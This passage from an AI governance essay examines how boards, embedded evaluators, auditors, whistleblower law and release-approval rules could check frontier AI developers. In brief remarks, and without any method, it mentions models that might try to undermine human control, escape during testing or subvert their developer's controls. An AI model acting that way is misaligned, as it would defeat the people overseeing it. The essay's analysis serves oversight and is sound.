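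Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Anthropic would have to explain that decision publicly while claiming to be open to inspection, which is a real deterrent but a weaker one than a law.

Funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, to evaluate it. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. If several developers paid into one fund and someone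 else assigned the inspectors, an evaluator would risk less by criticising any one developer.

### Audits, whistleblowers and internal auditors

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law requires the audits, a company cannot legally end them if it dislikes them. But developers now release several models a year, so an annual audit will come too late for most release decisions.

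Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but will know no better than other experts whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

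California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish employees who work on severe risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to act on it. The companies must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter, except any director whom a report accuses. This gives the board a legal right to information that the chief executive may not want it to have. But a quarterly report may come too late to affect a release, and the law does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to. A tester who thinks an ambiguous result deserves more attention may also not consider it dangerous enough to report.

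Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has proposed that AI developers set up an internal audit function. Its employees would report to the board instead of to senior managers, and would check whether the company's risk management works. They could also receive whistleblowers' reports. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors slow a company down, that managers can win them over, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. NYSE requires its listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Extending their work from accounts to model testing would be a small formal change, but the company would have to hire people who can tell when a safety test is weak.

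Unlike a head of safety testing who sits on the board, an internal auditor has no tests of their own to defend. To protect that independence, the board should choose the chief auditor, set their pay, and decide when to dismiss them.

### Rules that spare directors a confrontation

Most evidence from boardrooms suggests that directors rarely vote against a chief executive's proposal. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but a company could instead forbid a release until its committee has recorded its approval, so that the release would not go ahead if the directors did nothing. Drug companies similarly cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it.

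Suppose a committee has five members. Two want to stop a model, two want to release it, and one is unsure and abstains. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs the votes of a majority of the members present, which here is three. If the company can release a model unless the committee votes to halt it, the model is released, because the motion to halt gets only two votes. If release needs the committee's approval, the motion to release also fails, and the chief executive has to convince the unsure member before the model can be released.

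Compulsory approval could still become a formality. The Israeli boards approved nearly everything, usually without seeing an alternative. The committee would do better if management had to present at least one other option, such as a limited release or another month of testing, and if an outside assessor briefed the members without management present. The rule should also cover internal use and large training runs, because the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 happened before release.

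Directors also need less courage if they set thresholds in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already have some, but a threshold helps only if someone other than the chief executive decides when a model has crossed it. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether a model had crossed one. A board could require that if an outside assessor finds it plausible that a model has crossed a threshold, the company must treat the threshold as crossed until the directors vote otherwise.

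A stricter rule would cause unnecessary delays. In an invented example, a company has 20 models, two of them dangerous, and a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. On average, the test flags 1.6 dangerous models and 3.6 safe ones. If every flag automatically delays a release, the company delays more than twice as many safe models as dangerous ones. If the directors must vote to delay each flagged model and do so 40% of the time, they delay only 0.64 dangerous models and 1.44 safe ones. The automatic rule delays about one more dangerous model and about two more safe ones. For a harm on the scale that SB 53 describes, most people outside the company would probably accept the additional needless delays.

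Publishing reasons would help people outside the boardroom respond. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence about risk because standards cannot develop from private judgements. Companies will object that the evidence could help competitors or criminals. They could still publish the committee's decision, the vote count and a short statement from anyone who dissented. In China, investors, banks and the securities regulator all reacted to disclosed dissent, even though the proposals usually passed.

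Directors also need protection from losing their seats. A non-renewable six-year term would remove the hope of reappointment, which seems to discourage dissent among Chinese directors in their first term. Limits on removal like Israel's would protect directors from a controlling shareholder. Even with both rules, directors could still hope for a paid job at the company later, so a temporary ban on such jobs would help, as it would with Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors include "cool off periods", which address a similar problem.

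### How the remedies affect the four conditions

| Remedy | Legal power | Information | Willingness | Making a decision hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors whom employees elect | Usually a minority of votes | Better, from colleagues | Weak if staff admire the chief executive | Better if staff support them |
| Directors whom minority shareholders approve | Usually a minority of votes | Little change | Better against a founder, weak against investors | Better if the founder cannot remove them |
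| Directors whom a regulator approves | No change | Better if the regulator insists on expertise | Slightly better | Some outside support |
| Embedded inspectors | None | Much better | Better, because directors can cite evidence | Better if findings are public |
| Audits, whistleblower law, internal auditors | None | Better, but often slow | Little change | Little change |
| Approval before release | Stronger | Better, because management must make its case | Directors need less of it | Better, unless the board can repeal the rule |
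| Thresholds fixed in advance | Stronger | Depends on the tests | Directors need less of it | Better, unless the board can repeal the rule |
| Protected terms | No change | No change | Better | Better |

No single remedy covers all four conditions. Unless a rule makes directors respond, inspection may only leave a record that someone warned them. The easiest useful combination to adopt is probably to have an outside assessor send unredacted reports to a committee that must approve each release. This would not need a new law, and OpenAI already has half of it. The committee's authority would have to rest on the charter or on an agreement with an outsider, as the authority of OpenAI's committee partly rests on an agreement with California.

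### Delay, scarce experts, captured appointers and rivals

Developers might wait weeks for a decision from a committee that meets rarely. Members could agree to decide within a fixed period and could exempt urgent security repairs and minor updates in advance.

Expertise is a harder problem, because directors whom employees, shareholders or officials choose may know little about AI, and the people who know most have often worked at the companies. But directors do not have to run the tests themselves if they can question a tester who does not work for the chief executive. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If another team can repeat a test, directors do not have to trust the first team as much.

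Any new appointer could be captured too. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. Governments are no safer by default, since a minister could reward allies with seats, and the Israeli government's appointees seldom resisted management. Capture would be harder if one body nominated directors, as the trust does, and another could refuse them, as British regulators can with bank chairs. The two would sometimes deadlock and leave a seat empty, so the company would need a rule for vacancies that does not give the chief executive the casting vote.

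One objection to halting is that a company that stops will lose to competitors that do not. The objection is strongest when rivals will match a release within weeks, because a halt may then save few lives. It is much weaker when a model could escape during testing or undermine its developer's controls, because the developer creates that danger itself and can prevent it by stopping, whatever its rivals do.

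Inspection could also make rivals more willing to stop together. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Inspecting several competitors at once is feasible. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose. An agreement to slow down would need stronger terms, because a company breaking it could use the same right to hide the evidence.
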